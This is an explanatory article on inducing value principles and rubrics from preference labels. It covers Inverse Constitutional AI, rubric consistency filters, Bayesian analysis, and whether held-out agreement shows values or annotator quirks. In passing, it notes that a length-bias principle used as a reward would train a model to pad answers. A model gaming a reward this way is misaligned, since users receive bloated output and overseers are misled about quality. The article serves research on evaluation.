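# Judging Induced Value Principles by the Preference Data They Came From

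## Preference labels, written principles and the held-out test

Companies that build language models collect large numbers of judgements about which of two answers is better, and use them to train new models and compare existing ones. The judgements usually come without reasons, so several research groups now ask a language model to write down principles that would explain them. The results read like statements of values, such as "choose the more truthful answer" or "choose the more polite answer". Researchers normally check the principles by measuring how well they predict other judgements from the same collection. A good score shows that the principles can predict those judgements, but it is much less clear what else it shows.

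### Preference pairs and the people who label them

Each item in this data is a *preference pair*, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the preferred response. The *annotator* is the person or AI model that supplied the label. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors whose labels shaped InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on preference data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a later dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, reports more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, with three to five judging each pair. The AI model GPT-4 labelled two other datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. On Arena, a public website that shows two models' answers side by side, any visitor can vote.

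Annotators' instructions vary, as do the annotators themselves. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic dialogue dataset for which crowdworkers largely decided for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. The researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs and found roughly 63% agreement, where chance would give 50%. Wang and colleagues instead gave annotators several pages of rules that rank overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and normally use length and complexity only as tie-breakers. Under these rules, an annotator who considers two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one.

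Because of that last rule, if a model later reads these labels and writes "prefer the more concise response", the principle may reflect either something the annotators value or an instruction in their handbook. Ouyang and colleagues told the same team to put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. So a label depends on the whole *source distribution*, the mix of prompts, responses, annotators and instructions behind a dataset.

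The labels don't record most of this. Each pair records a choice but not the reason for it, as Clifford, Amir and colleagues stress in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026). The NVIDIA dataset is a partial exception, since its annotators added a justification of one or two sentences.

### How labels train models and rank them

People can only label so many pairs. A *reward model* extends their labels to responses that nobody has judged: it takes a prompt $q$ and a response $y$ and returns a number, $R(q, y)$. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) sets out the common assumption, which ties the gap between two scores to the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other:

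$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid q) = \sigma\big(R(q, y_a) - R(q, y_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the responses that annotators preferred tend to score above the ones they rejected. Further training then pushes a language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues write that it aligns a model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own labelers and researchers, rather than with human values in a broader sense.

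Rankings use the same formula to compare whole models instead of single responses. Arena fits Bradley–Terry ratings, based on the statistical model behind the equation above, to its users' votes and orders its leaderboard by those ratings. The site, writing under the name LMArena, says these votes have already changed how developers train models and which ones they release.

### Constitutions, rubrics and the judge model

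In this field, a *constitution* is a short list of general principles for guiding or judging responses across many prompts. A *rubric* is a set of scoring criteria, and some rubrics apply to only one prompt. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines rubrics this way and distinguishes hard rules stated in the prompt, such as a word limit, from principles about quality, such as sound reasoning. The two terms overlap, however, since *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) studies rubrics that apply across many prompts and counts constitutions among them. Rubrics often add a numerical score. In the format that *ExecRubrics* (2026) describes, each criterion is worth a number of points, and a response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it satisfies, divided by the total positive points available.

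A principle such as "choose the more helpful response" has to be applied to two actual responses. In practice, this is done by a *judge model*, a language model that receives the principles together with the pair and picks a winner. Roy and colleagues treat the rubric and judge model as a single measuring instrument, because changing the rubric changes what the same judge model measures. Clifford and colleagues found that the choice of model also matters, since different models often disagree about which response a given principle favours.

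### Constitutional AI and its inverse

Principles can come before the labels or after them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method in which they come first. Researchers at Anthropic wrote 16 principles about harmlessness. Under one of them, the model should choose the less harmful of two responses, favouring what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. An AI assistant then produced two responses to each of 182,831 prompts. A second model received each pair with one randomly drawn principle and assigned each response a probability of being the better one, which served as the label. The team combined these labels with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a reward model on the combined data, and used it to train the assistant.

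Labels of this kind are easy to trace to a principle, because the principle was in the prompt, though the prompt doesn't show how the model understood it. The method also didn't establish whether the 16 principles were any good. The researchers wrote that they had selected them in an ad hoc manner for research purposes, and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turned the task round. The labels already exist, the reasons behind them are unknown, and a language model has to propose principles that fit. Formally, the task is to find the constitution $c$, of at most $n$ principles, that achieves

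$$\arg\max_{c} \; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

where $p_o$ stands for the original labels and $p_M(c)$ for the labels that a judge model $M$ gives when it follows $c$. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match. The limit $n$ keeps the list short enough for a person to read, at the price of losing detail. Methods for carrying out the search differ, but the output, whether its makers present it as a constitution or as a rubric, is a set of *induced principles*.

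In Constitutional AI, the principle helped determine the label, whereas an induced principle is a hypothesis about labels that annotators have already given for their own reasons. The formula does not include those reasons or measure whether the principles are worth following.

### Held-out data

The standard way to test a hypothesis in machine learning is to split the data, build the system on the training part, and score it on the *held-out* part, which the system has never seen. Researchers do this to catch memorisation. From a single pair about tax forms, a model might write "prefer the response that mentions tax forms", which fits that pair perfectly but is useless on the next. Scoring on unseen pairs exposes this problem, which a score on the training pairs would hide. If the split is random, the held-out pairs are as good as fresh draws from the same source, so the score estimates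 how well the system will do on further cases of the same kind. For a spam filter, that is usually all anyone wants to know, because the label (spam or not spam) is what the user cares about.

The corresponding figure for induced principles is *held-out agreement*, which is how often the judge model, given the principles, picks the response labelled as preferred in unseen pairs from the same dataset. In their main test on human labels, Findeis and colleagues induced principles from 65 pairs and scored them on a different 65, repeating this with six random seeds. Roy and colleagues extracted rubrics from 1,000 pairs and scored them on a separate 3,000.

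What a held-out score shows depends on what the researchers held out. Ouyang and colleagues took test prompts only from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. They also divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models were 69.6% accurate on the unseen labelers and 72.4% accurate on labelers from the training groups. This small drop is good evidence that the models had not just learned the habits of particular individuals. But every group went through the same recruitment and followed the same instructions, so the experiment could not reveal a habit that all of them shared.

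### One pair, one principle, one test

In an invented example, a user asks whether bleach and vinegar are safe to use together on a shower. The first response is "No, never do that." The second is "No. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which can injure your lungs, so use only one of them." The annotator prefers the second. A language model takes the pair and its label as input and proposes the principle *select the response that gives a reason for its advice*.

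Suppose the user in a held-out pair asks whether to repot an orchid in bloom. One response is "Wait until it has finished flowering." The other is "Wait, because repotting it now may make the plant drop its flowers." The judge model receives the principle, the prompt and both responses, but not the label, and picks the second response. If the annotator also picked the second response, the pair counts as a match. Otherwise it counts as a miss. If 132 of 200 held-out pairs match, held-out agreement is 66%.

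Another model might have drawn the principle *select the longer response* from the shower pair. That principle also favours the second answer about the orchid, so it gets the match too, and its score on these two pairs is the same as that of the principle about giving reasons. Most annotators would probably endorse giving reasons, but length for its own sake looks more like a *quirk*, a regular influence on labels that the annotators, or the people an AI system serves, would not endorse as a reason.

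Someone might make three separate claims about a set of induced principles: that they predict the labels, that they state what the annotators cared about, and that they are a good standard for an AI system. Held-out agreement directly tests the claim about prediction. Does a high score also support either of the other two? If not, what independent evidence would?

### From description to reward

The difference between these claims would matter less if induced principles were only used to describe datasets. Prediction may even be enough for finding bias. Findeis and colleagues point out that an undesirable principle that fits the labels is a cause for concern even if no annotator followed it on purpose. "Select the longer response" is a useful finding in a bias audit, but using it as a reward would train a model to pad its answers.

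Induced rubrics already serve as rewards. Liu and colleagues have a language model contrast preferred and rejected responses and write a rubric from the difference. They keep the rubric only if the same model reproduces the label when given the rubric. They use the remaining rubrics to train a reward model, which they then use to train a language model. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar method to multimodal systems. It generates five candidate rubrics per labelled pair by default, discards those that fail to support the original preference, and merges the rest into one evaluation protocol. During reinforcement learning, the response that the judge model prefers earns a fixed positive reward and the other a fixed negative one.

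Both pipelines accept a rubric if it agrees with the labels it was derived from, which is a weaker test than agreement with held-out labels. Liu and colleagues also report gains on separate instruction-following and medical benchmarks. According to Roy and colleagues, rubrics now underpin prominent benchmarks, guide judge models and supply training signals, and a flaw in a reusable rubric can affect an entire benchmark or training run.

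## How principles are induced from preference labels

Nobody can find the best constitution by trying every possible list of principles, because there is no end to the sentences a principle could consist of. Researchers instead have a language model write candidate principles from actual preference pairs, then cut the candidates down. Labels can steer this work at five points:

- **Proposing:** the model sees the label when it writes a candidate.
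- **Filtering:** the labels decide which candidates to throw out.
- **Selecting:** the labels decide which survivors make the final list.
- **Weighting:** the labels set how much each principle counts.
- **Scoring:** the labels supply the figure that the researchers report at the end.

The more of the first four a method uses, the more its principles owe to agreement with labels before anyone measures that agreement.

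### Inverse Constitutional AI, step by step

Most later work starts from ICAI, the algorithm of Findeis and colleagues. According to *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (Henneking and Beger, 2025), Kostolansky developed a similar approach in a 2024 thesis, also combining prompting with clustering.

In the first step of ICAI, *generation*, a language model reads one labeled pair at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice. By default, it uses two differently worded prompts, each asking for several principles, because the wording affects whether the model writes general or specific rules, and positive or negative ones. From the shower pair in the previous section, it might write "select the response that gives a reason", "select the longer response" and "select the response that mentions chlorine gas".

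The next two steps remove duplicates. In *clustering*, an embedding model turns every principle into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the k-means algorithm sorts the vectors into $k$ groups. In *subsampling*, the program draws one principle at random from each group. Neither step uses the labels. Findeis and colleagues warn that if $k$ is too small, a good principle may share a group with a worse one and be dropped before testing.

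The *testing* step uses the labels again. The judge model reads a pair of responses and a batch of principles. For each principle, it votes for the first response, the second response, or "not relevant", depending on which response fits the principle better and whether the principle applies. The program compares these votes with the labels and counts the correct, incorrect and not-relevant votes for each principle.

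*Filtering* then discards principles that do not help to reproduce the labels. It also discards any principle that the judge model found relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, which is probably too specific to generalise. The program ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top $n$. An optional last step clusters the leading candidates again to avoid repetition in the final list.

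The ranking rewards breadth as well as accuracy. If a principle is relevant to $r$ pairs and its votes match the label on a share $a$ of them, its net score is

$$ra - r(1-a) = r(2a-1)$$

With 100 training pairs, a principle that applies to 80 of them and is right 60% of the time scores 16. One that applies to 12 and is right on 11 scores only 10, though it is far more reliable. The 10% threshold can also override this ranking. A principle that applies to nine pairs and is right on all of them would score 9, ahead of one that applies to all 100 and is right on 54, but only the second is kept. Rare but serious considerations are therefore at a disadvantage. If medical emergencies come up in 5% of a dataset's prompts, a principle about emergencies alone can't be included in the constitution at the default setting, however strongly the annotators hold it.

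The final score in the main experiment is agreement on held-out pairs. Two smaller case studies, on individual Arena users and on demographic groups, had too few labels to split, so Findeis and colleagues induced and scored the principles on the same pairs. One Arena user had given only nine labels.

The team also removed parts of the algorithm to see what each contributed. Performance fell most when they dropped the testing and filtering steps. Without them, the constitutions did no better than chance on data whose labels go against a language model's usual preferences. Much of ICAI's fit comes from checking the candidate principles against the other labels afterwards, since showing the model a label when it writes a principle is evidently not enough.

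### Rewriting principles that are too narrow

Henneking and Beger ran ICAI and found that many candidate principles were too specific to the preference pair they came from. One was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", which is a hot sauce. ICAI can discard such a principle but never rewrites it, so it also loses whatever was useful in the underlying pair. Random subsampling adds to the problem because it may pick the hot-sauce principle to represent its group.

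Their first revision changes the generation prompt to ask for more general principles and selects the principle nearest the centre of each group instead of a random one. A second revision groups the pairs before generating any principles. Three embedding models represent the content, style and sentiment of each response, and the program clusters pairs by the difference between their two responses. The language model is then given a triplet of similar pairs and prompted to generate a principle that they share. Henneking and Beger tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the principle behind each pair. In each of the five best triplets, at least two of the three pairs came from the same principle.

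They also tried adding UltraFeedback's numerical ratings to the generation prompt alongside the choices, which raised agreement by three percentage points with no other change. For the UltraFeedback experiments, they had already dropped pairs whose ratings differed by less than two points, reasoning that small differences could produce wrong principles. This filtering is reasonable if the aim is a clear signal, but it means the constitution describes only the clearest choices of the annotator, GPT-4.

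Clifford and colleagues add the missing rewriting step in a method they call ICAI+. It tests each candidate principle on a sample of training pairs to measure coverage and accuracy. *Coverage* is the share of pairs to which the judge model finds the principle applicable, and *accuracy* is the share of those on which the judge's choice under the principle matches the label. ICAI+ drops candidates that fall below a minimum on either measure early, so it doesn't have to test them on every pair. If a principle's accuracy is middling, the program collects a few pairs on which it succeeded and a few on which it failed, and a language model rewrites it to be more general and less ambiguous. The new version goes back into the pool for testing.

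The labels determine which cases the rewriting model treats as failures. If the principle "prefer the more detailed answer" fails on pairs where the detail was wrong, the model might rewrite it as "prefer the more detailed answer, provided that the details are accurate", which is closer to what most people would endorse. But the same procedure would make "prefer the longer answer" fit the labels better by adding "unless the user asked for a short one". The procedure corrects a principle only where the labels contradict it, and a quirk that the annotators follow consistently produces few contradictions.

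In their experiments, Clifford and colleagues also select principles differently, both for ICAI+ and for the plain ICAI they compare it with. The program builds a constitution of 30 principles by repeatedly adding the one that most improves a majority vote on the training labels, rather than ranking principles individually. This rule favors principles that correct the mistakes of those already chosen over principles that duplicate existing ones. Clifford and colleagues found that better coverage and accuracy for single principles raised agreement for the whole constitution by only about one percentage point, so the usual measures of a principle's quality do little to predict how it will work alongside others.

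### Rubrics that must reproduce their own label

ICAI tests a principle on many pairs. Methods that write a rubric for one prompt usually test it on the pair it came from.

Liu and colleagues do this in OpenRubrics with the filter described in the previous section, which they call *preference–label consistency*. If a prompt has more than two responses, the language model receives them in order of preference, and the filter checks every pair. The rubric must get at least half of the pairs right. With three responses, for example, there are three pairs, so a rubric that gets two right passes, and the pair it got wrong is dropped from the training data.

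Many of the labels that Liu and colleagues describe as human came from models or programs. Those in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's scores. For the science and medical data, two reward models ranked responses written by other language models. For a set of instruction-following prompts, small programs checked whether each response followed the instructions. A rubric that passes the filter on the medical data can reproduce the ranking of two reward models, which is not the same as capturing what patients or doctors want. Liu and colleagues caution that the rubrics may still carry biases from the underlying models and datasets.

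*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the responses before writing a rubric. A language model first profiles each response on the dimensions that matter for the task, such as logic or safety, and must support every judgement with a passage from the instruction and one from the response. A larger model then compares the profiles of the chosen and rejected responses and writes a short rubric from the contrast. A final filter again keeps the rubric only if it leads to the labelled choice. In one example, the rejected response broke off mid-sentence, and the rubric required that the answer not do so.

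The CDRRM paper calls the differences it isolates "causal". The quoted passages show that a difference exists in the text, which guards against invented criteria. Showing that the difference affected the annotator's choice would require changing it and collecting a new label, which the method does not do.

Another experiment in the same paper shows a weakness of filtering whole rubrics. Most rubrics in the existing data contained at least seven criteria. When the researchers deleted one to three of them at random and retrained the reward model, its validation accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points. They conclude that many criteria are redundant. A rubric can therefore pass a consistency filter because of one or two criteria, and the filter then keeps the others too, including some that have nothing to do with the annotator's choice.

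*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), whose method others call Auto-Rubric, goes further by repairing rubrics that fail. If the judge model picks the wrong response, a language model revises the rubric and tries again, up to ten times. The rubrics reach more than 90% accuracy after three to five rounds, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign that every pair provides a high-quality signal. If this is accuracy on the pairs the rubrics came from, as the procedure suggests, it is weak evidence of that. Each check has only two possible outcomes, and five independent coin flips would include at least one success 97% of the time. Revisions are not coin flips, but a model that is given the answer and can keep trying will nearly always find some rubric that leads to it.

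There is better evidence that the check is useful. Xie and colleagues compared it with revising the rubrics without consulting the label, and tested both versions on two outside benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, revision brought a gain of 2.4 percentage points with the check and 2.1 without it. On RM-Bench, revision raised accuracy by 2.0 points with the check and slightly lowered it without. *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, which uses the same generate-and-verify loop for images, calls the check a "weak safeguard" against errors that reinforce themselves.

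### What a consistency filter counts as good

All these filters apply the same rule. Write $J$ for the judge model, $R$ for the rubric and $\ell$ for the label on responses $y_a$ and $y_b$ to the prompt $q$. For a single pair, the rule is

$$\text{keep } R \quad \text{if and only if} \quad J(q, y_a, y_b; R) = \ell$$

A rubric passes the filter if it leads the judge model to the labelled response, whatever the rubric says. "Prefer the answer that explains the danger" and "prefer the longer answer" are treated equally if both do this. When a paper then calls the surviving rubrics "reliable" or "high-quality", these terms mean that the judge model agreed with the label. Finding that the survivors fit the pairs they came from would add nothing new, since the filter has removed all the rubrics that did not.

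The filter checks criteria for consistency with the labels, which catches many cases where a language model has misread a pair, written a criterion that favors the wrong response, or written one too vague to apply. It works well to the extent that the labels are right.

When a label is wrong, the filter removes accurate rubrics and keeps those that rationalise the mistake. Suppose annotators would, on reflection, reverse 10 of their 100 choices. For those ten pairs, a rubric that describes what they really care about leads a competent judge model to choose the response they rejected, so the filter deletes the rubric. Auto-Rubric's repeated revisions make a rationalisation more likely to survive, because they continue until one works or the attempts run out.

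ICAI has more protection against isolated mistakes because a principle must do well across the training set. In the main experiment, which had 65 training pairs, the 10% threshold alone requires a principle to be relevant to at least seven pairs. One hurried choice isn't enough for a principle to get through, but a consistent preference for longer answers can be, since principles that match the labels consistently get a higher net score.

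Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a similar filter without preference pairs. Their paper, *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, derives rubrics for a person's writing style from texts that the person wrote. It keeps a criterion only if enough of those same texts satisfy it, or all of them in the strictest setting. A criterion such as "writes in complete sentences" would pass this filter for almost anyone, so the paper adds a training stage that rewards rubrics for distinguishing another text by the same person from machine-written imitations.

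### Helpful and misleading rubrics

A filter gives a rubric a pass or a fail. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, turn the same idea into a measure of degree and then train models on it. For each pair, a base model writes 16 rubrics without seeing the label. The same model then judges the pair once with no rubric and once with each of the 16. If $c$ stands for the prompt and its two responses, $\ell$ for the labelled choice and $\bar{\ell}$ for the opposite one, the margin under rubric $r$ is

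$$m(r) = \log p(\ell \mid c, r) - \log p(\bar{\ell} \mid c, r)$$

A positive margin means that the model leans towards the labelled response. With $m_\emptyset$ for the margin without a rubric, the definitions are:

$$\text{helpful: } m(r) > \max(0, m_\emptyset) \qquad\qquad \text{misleading: } m(r) < \min(0, m_\emptyset)$$

Suppose the model starts with a margin of 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% probability for the labelled response. A rubric that raises the margin to 1.1, or 75%, is helpful. One that lowers it to −0.3, or 43%, is misleading, because the model now chooses the other response. One that lowers it to 0.1 is neither helpful nor misleading, because the model still chooses the labelled response.

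For each pair, Kawabata and Sugawara keep the most helpful rubric and the most misleading one, and drop the pair if either kind is missing. This left 4,903 of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one base model and 4,648 for the other. They train a rubric generator to write rubrics more like the helpful examples and less like the misleading ones. They also train the judge model to classify a rubric as helpful or misleading before it chooses a response, and reward it for matching the earlier classification. In use, the judge model ignores any rubric it classifies as misleading and chooses a response without one.

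These definitions classify a rubric by whether it moves the judge model towards the labelled preference, regardless of whether the rubric is sensible. For example, one answer to a question about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge might be short and give a safe figure, while another is long and well organised but gives a dangerous one. If the annotator prefers the long answer, the rubric "check that the storage time is safe" counts as misleading because it moves the judge model towards the short answer, while "reward thorough, well-organised answers" counts as helpful. If the annotator had noticed the error and preferred the short answer, the classifications would be reversed. In C2's training data, which comes from UltraFeedback, GPT-4 supplied the "correct preference".

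Kawabata and Sugawara do offer evidence that training on these labels taught more than a preference for polished responses. C2 also improved on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs combine a better but plainer answer with a worse but more attractive one. GPT-5 also rated the trained generator's rubrics higher on a five-point scale, with the mean rising from 2.11 to 2.66 for one base model and from 3.15 to 3.52 for the other. These ratings are not fully independent of the labels, because the scale partly measures how well a rubric separates the chosen response from the rejected one.

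### Choosing and weighting the criteria

A method that writes rubrics pair by pair ends up with hundreds or thousands of criteria. Auto-Rubric reduces them without using labels. It represents each rubric as a vector and looks for a small set $R$ whose vectors point in different directions, as measured by the *coding rate*:

$$C(E_R) = \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det\!\left( I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|} E_R^{\top} E_R \right)$$

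Here $E_R$ is the matrix whose columns are the rubric vectors, $|R|$ is the number of rubrics, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that Xie and colleagues set at 0.5. If the vectors have length 1, a single rubric has a rate of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 5$, about 0.80. Adding a duplicate leaves the rate unchanged, while adding a rubric whose vector is at right angles to the first raises it to $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 9$, about 1.10. The program adds whichever rubric raises the rate most and stops when further batches barely raise it.

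On NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, the method stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which a language model then grouped under five headings. Xie and colleagues infer that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences. The coding rate can't establish this, because it only measures whether new rubrics resemble earlier ones. It would also level off if the language model had a limited stock of phrases for explaining why one answer is better, even if the annotators' reasons were far more varied.

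PReMISE, the framework of Roy and colleagues, is the clearest example of selecting principles without regard to which response the labels prefer. A model lists between 5 and 15 criteria on which the two responses in a pair differ and scores both responses on each. The program then groups similar criteria, and a language model rewrites each group as one, for up to ten rounds. On UltraFeedback this reduced 3,151 candidates to 711. Forty of those each came from at least ten original candidates, and the program picked 20 of the 40, favouring criteria that came from many candidates and had little overlap.

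A criterion can do well in this process because it often separates two responses, even if annotators don't consistently favour either side. Roy and colleagues give the example of length, which may distinguish many pairs even though the longer response wins only about half of them. They therefore add a step that keeps a criterion only if the chosen response outscores the rejected one on a large enough share of the pairs. Readers can compare the original list of ways responses differ with the shorter list of differences that predict which response annotators chose.

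Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, give the labels the most control. They build a shared bank of criteria from labelled pairs, and for each criterion $i$ the judge model compares two responses and returns a number $z_i$ between −1.25 and 1.25. A weighted sum then decides between the responses:

$$F(q, y_a, y_b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(q)\, w_i\, z_i(q, y_a, y_b)$$

The weight $w_i$ measures how much a criterion matters in general, and $\alpha_i(q)$ measures how much it matters for this prompt, so a criterion about code can have no effect on a question about cooking. Suppose two criteria are active, with combined weights of 0.8 and 0.4. If the first favours response $a$ and the second favours $b$, both as strongly as possible, then $F$ is $0.8 \times 1.25 - 0.4 \times 1.25 = 0.5$, and $a$ wins.

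Sun and colleagues fit both sets of weights to the labels by minimising the average of $\log(1 + e^{-F})$ over the training pairs, plus a penalty for relying on near-duplicates. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective for training a reward model, with $F$ in place of the difference between two scores. The criteria are readable, but their influence comes from the same kind of fitting that produces an ordinary reward model.

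After each round, the program collects the pairs that the current weights get wrong or barely get right, and a language model writes new criteria for them. These pairs may well contain subtle distinctions that earlier criteria missed, but mislabelled pairs will also tend to collect among them, so the method focuses on explaining the labels that may be least reliable. A language model also writes responses meant to be worse than the preferred one, and these enter the training data as rejected responses even though no annotator has compared them.

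Sparse autoencoders let researchers wait longer before using the preference labels. Movva and colleagues did this in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), which Clifford and colleagues describe as an alternative to ICAI's language-model pipeline. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Here the input is the difference between the vectors of two responses, so each feature captures one way paired responses tend to differ. A language model examines pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words. A regression then uses the labels to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a response's chance of being preferred.

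This order lets a reader see when the labels could not have reflected a preference, because if the responses in a dataset rarely differ in honesty, no feature for honesty will emerge. By contrast, when an ICAI constitution omits honesty, a reader cannot tell whether the annotators were indifferent to it or never had to choose between more and less honest responses. The regression still measures association with the labels, so a large coefficient for length would not show whether annotators valued length.

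### Where labels enter each method

The scoring column gives the main source of the labels used to calculate each method's reported accuracy. "Other benchmarks" means preference labels from datasets built separately from the training data.

| Method | Proposing | Filtering | Selecting | Weighting | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAI, Findeis and colleagues | Label in the prompt | Votes checked against training labels | Correct minus incorrect votes | None | Held-out pairs; the same pairs in small case studies |
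| Revised ICAI, Henneking and Beger | Label in the prompt; ratings too in one variant | As in ICAI | As in ICAI | None | Held-out pairs |
| ICAI+, Clifford and colleagues | Label in the prompt; rewriting from successes and failures | Minimum accuracy on a training sample | Majority-vote accuracy on training labels (also used for their ICAI baseline) | Only in variants that fit decision trees | Held-out pairs |
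| OpenRubrics, Liu and colleagues | Order of preference in the prompt | Rubric must reproduce the label | No further step | Judge model trained on labels | Other benchmarks |
| CDRRM, Liu and colleagues | Contrast between chosen and rejected profiles | Rubric must reproduce the label | No further step | Judge model trained on labels in one version | Other benchmarks |
| Auto-Rubric, Xie and colleagues | Label in the prompt and in each revision | Rubric must reproduce the label | Coding rate, without labels | None | Other benchmarks |
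| C2, Kawabata and Sugawara | No label at first; labels later train the generator | Shift towards or away from the label | Strongest shift in each direction | Judge model learns which rubrics to trust | Other benchmarks |
| PReMISE, Roy and colleagues | Differences between the two responses | Added step: chosen response must usually score higher | Number of sources and diversity, without labels | None | Held-out pairs |
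| Support Vector Rubrics, Sun and colleagues | Contrast between chosen and rejected responses | Pruning, partly by fitted weight | Prompt-based selector fitted to labels | Weights fitted to labels | Other benchmarks |
| Sparse autoencoder, Movva and colleagues | No labels | No labels | Size of the fitted effect | Regression on labels | Held-out pairs |

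## The charge of circularity, premise by premise

Most of the methods above use preference labels to choose principles, and several of them use labels from the same dataset to score the result. A critic can object that this is circular. The full argument runs:

1. Researchers chose the principles because they reproduce labels from one source.
2. The held-out labels come from that same source.
3. Anything that regularly moves the labels, whether a value or a quirk, is therefore present in both parts of the data.
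4. So a principle that states a quirk scores as well as a principle that states a value, provided the two predict the labels equally well.

The conclusion is that a high score is no evidence that the principles state values.

Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrates the worry in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*. Someone tries to confirm a remembered train time by recalling a picture of the timetable, which is only another memory. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the same newspaper to make sure that a story is true. Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes his remark that "justification consists in appealing to something independent".

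The extra copies would still help the buyer catch a misprint in the first copy, or a smudge mistaken for a letter. Held-out pairs catch this kind of error too, such as the principle about tax forms that fitted one pair and no others. But held-out pairs are better than extra copies because they contain new prompts and responses, so a closer comparison is with someone who reads the same newspaper for another month. That reader gets good at predicting its headlines, including their slant, without finding out whether its reports are true.

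### How far each premise holds

The first premise is plainly true of ICAI but less true of PReMISE, which uses the direction of the labels only in an added step. The premise also matters less than it seems to, because "prefer the honest answer" would get the same held-out score whether it came from ICAI or from a philosopher who hadn't seen any labels. But the philosopher would have had grounds for the principle before the test. An induced principle is supported only by its fit with the labels, and a held-out score adds more support of the same kind.

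The second premise is true of ICAI, ICAI+ and PReMISE in their main experiments, but not of the rubric methods that report accuracy on other benchmarks. To charge those methods with circularity, a critic would need evidence that the benchmark's annotators share the quirk in question, which is quite plausible for a common quirk like length bias.

Whether the third premise holds depends on how researchers split the data. Suppose one annotator, who labelled a tenth of the pairs, dislikes exclamation marks. A random split by pair puts some of their labels in each part. Ouyang and colleagues split by annotator instead, which would have kept those labels in one part and exposed the dislike. Neither split exposes a quirk that all the annotators share.

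The fourth premise is close to arithmetic, because the score depends only on the judge model's picks and the labels. Suppose the two principles from the shower example, one about giving reasons and one about length, favour the same response in 180 of 200 held-out pairs, and the label agrees with them in 122 of those. In the other 20 pairs, one response is longer and the other gives a reason, so exactly one principle matches each label. If annotators chose the longer response in 10 of the 20, both principles score 132 out of 200, or 66%. If they chose it in 14, the length principle scores 68% and the reasons principle 64%. Pairs on which two principles disagree can therefore show which one predicts the labels better, but that one may be the quirk.

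The conclusion, however, is too strong as it stands. Let $E$ be a high held-out score, $V$ the hypothesis that a principle states a value, and $Q$ the hypothesis that it states a quirk. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(V \mid E)}{P(Q \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid V)}{P(E \mid Q)} \times \frac{P(V)}{P(Q)}$$

If values and quirks are equally good predictors, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the score does not change the odds between $V$ and $Q$. But a principle may also state nothing that affects the labels. Suppose that 30% of candidate principles state a value, 30% state a quirk and 40% state nothing relevant. Suppose also that a principle has an 80% chance of a high score if it is in either of the first two groups and a 10% chance if it is in the last. Among the high scorers, about 46% then state values, 46% state quirks and 8% state nothing relevant.

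A high score has raised the chance that a principle states a value from 30% to 46%. All of that gain comes from ruling out irrelevant principles, and the chance that the principle states a quirk has risen just as much. Held-out agreement is therefore evidence that a principle states a value, but not that it states a value rather than a quirk. This would change if someone knew, from something other than the labels, that values move the labels in a dataset more strongly than quirks do. The first ratio would then be above 1, and a high score would favour $V$.

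### Why a clean split does not help

The charge concerns a different problem from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. Overfitting, which held-out data is meant to catch, makes the held-out score lower than the training score, and more training data usually reduces the gap. A consistent quirk in the data causes no such gap. More data from the same source makes the quirk easier to detect as a predictor, so a principle about it becomes more likely to make the final list.

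Circularity is also different from data leakage, where test items or their labels get into training and inflate the held-out score. Researchers fix leakage by separating training and test data properly, which Findeis and colleagues had already done in their main experiment. Their score is a valid estimate of agreement with further labels from AlpacaEval, the dataset they used. The critic objects to what people infer from that estimate.

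### Three claims that come apart

The argument does not affect the claim that induced principles *predict the labels*. Shared quirks are harmless here, and even useful, because a principle that states one will work on new pairs for the same reason it worked on the old ones. Prediction is enough for someone who only wants more labels like the ones they have, and checking the principles against new labels of the same kind is the right test for that use. Findeis and colleagues induced constitutions from 100 human labels on helpfulness and 100 on harmlessness, then used each to label 1,000 new pairs of the same kind. In both cases, the judge model matched the human labels better with the constitution than without it.

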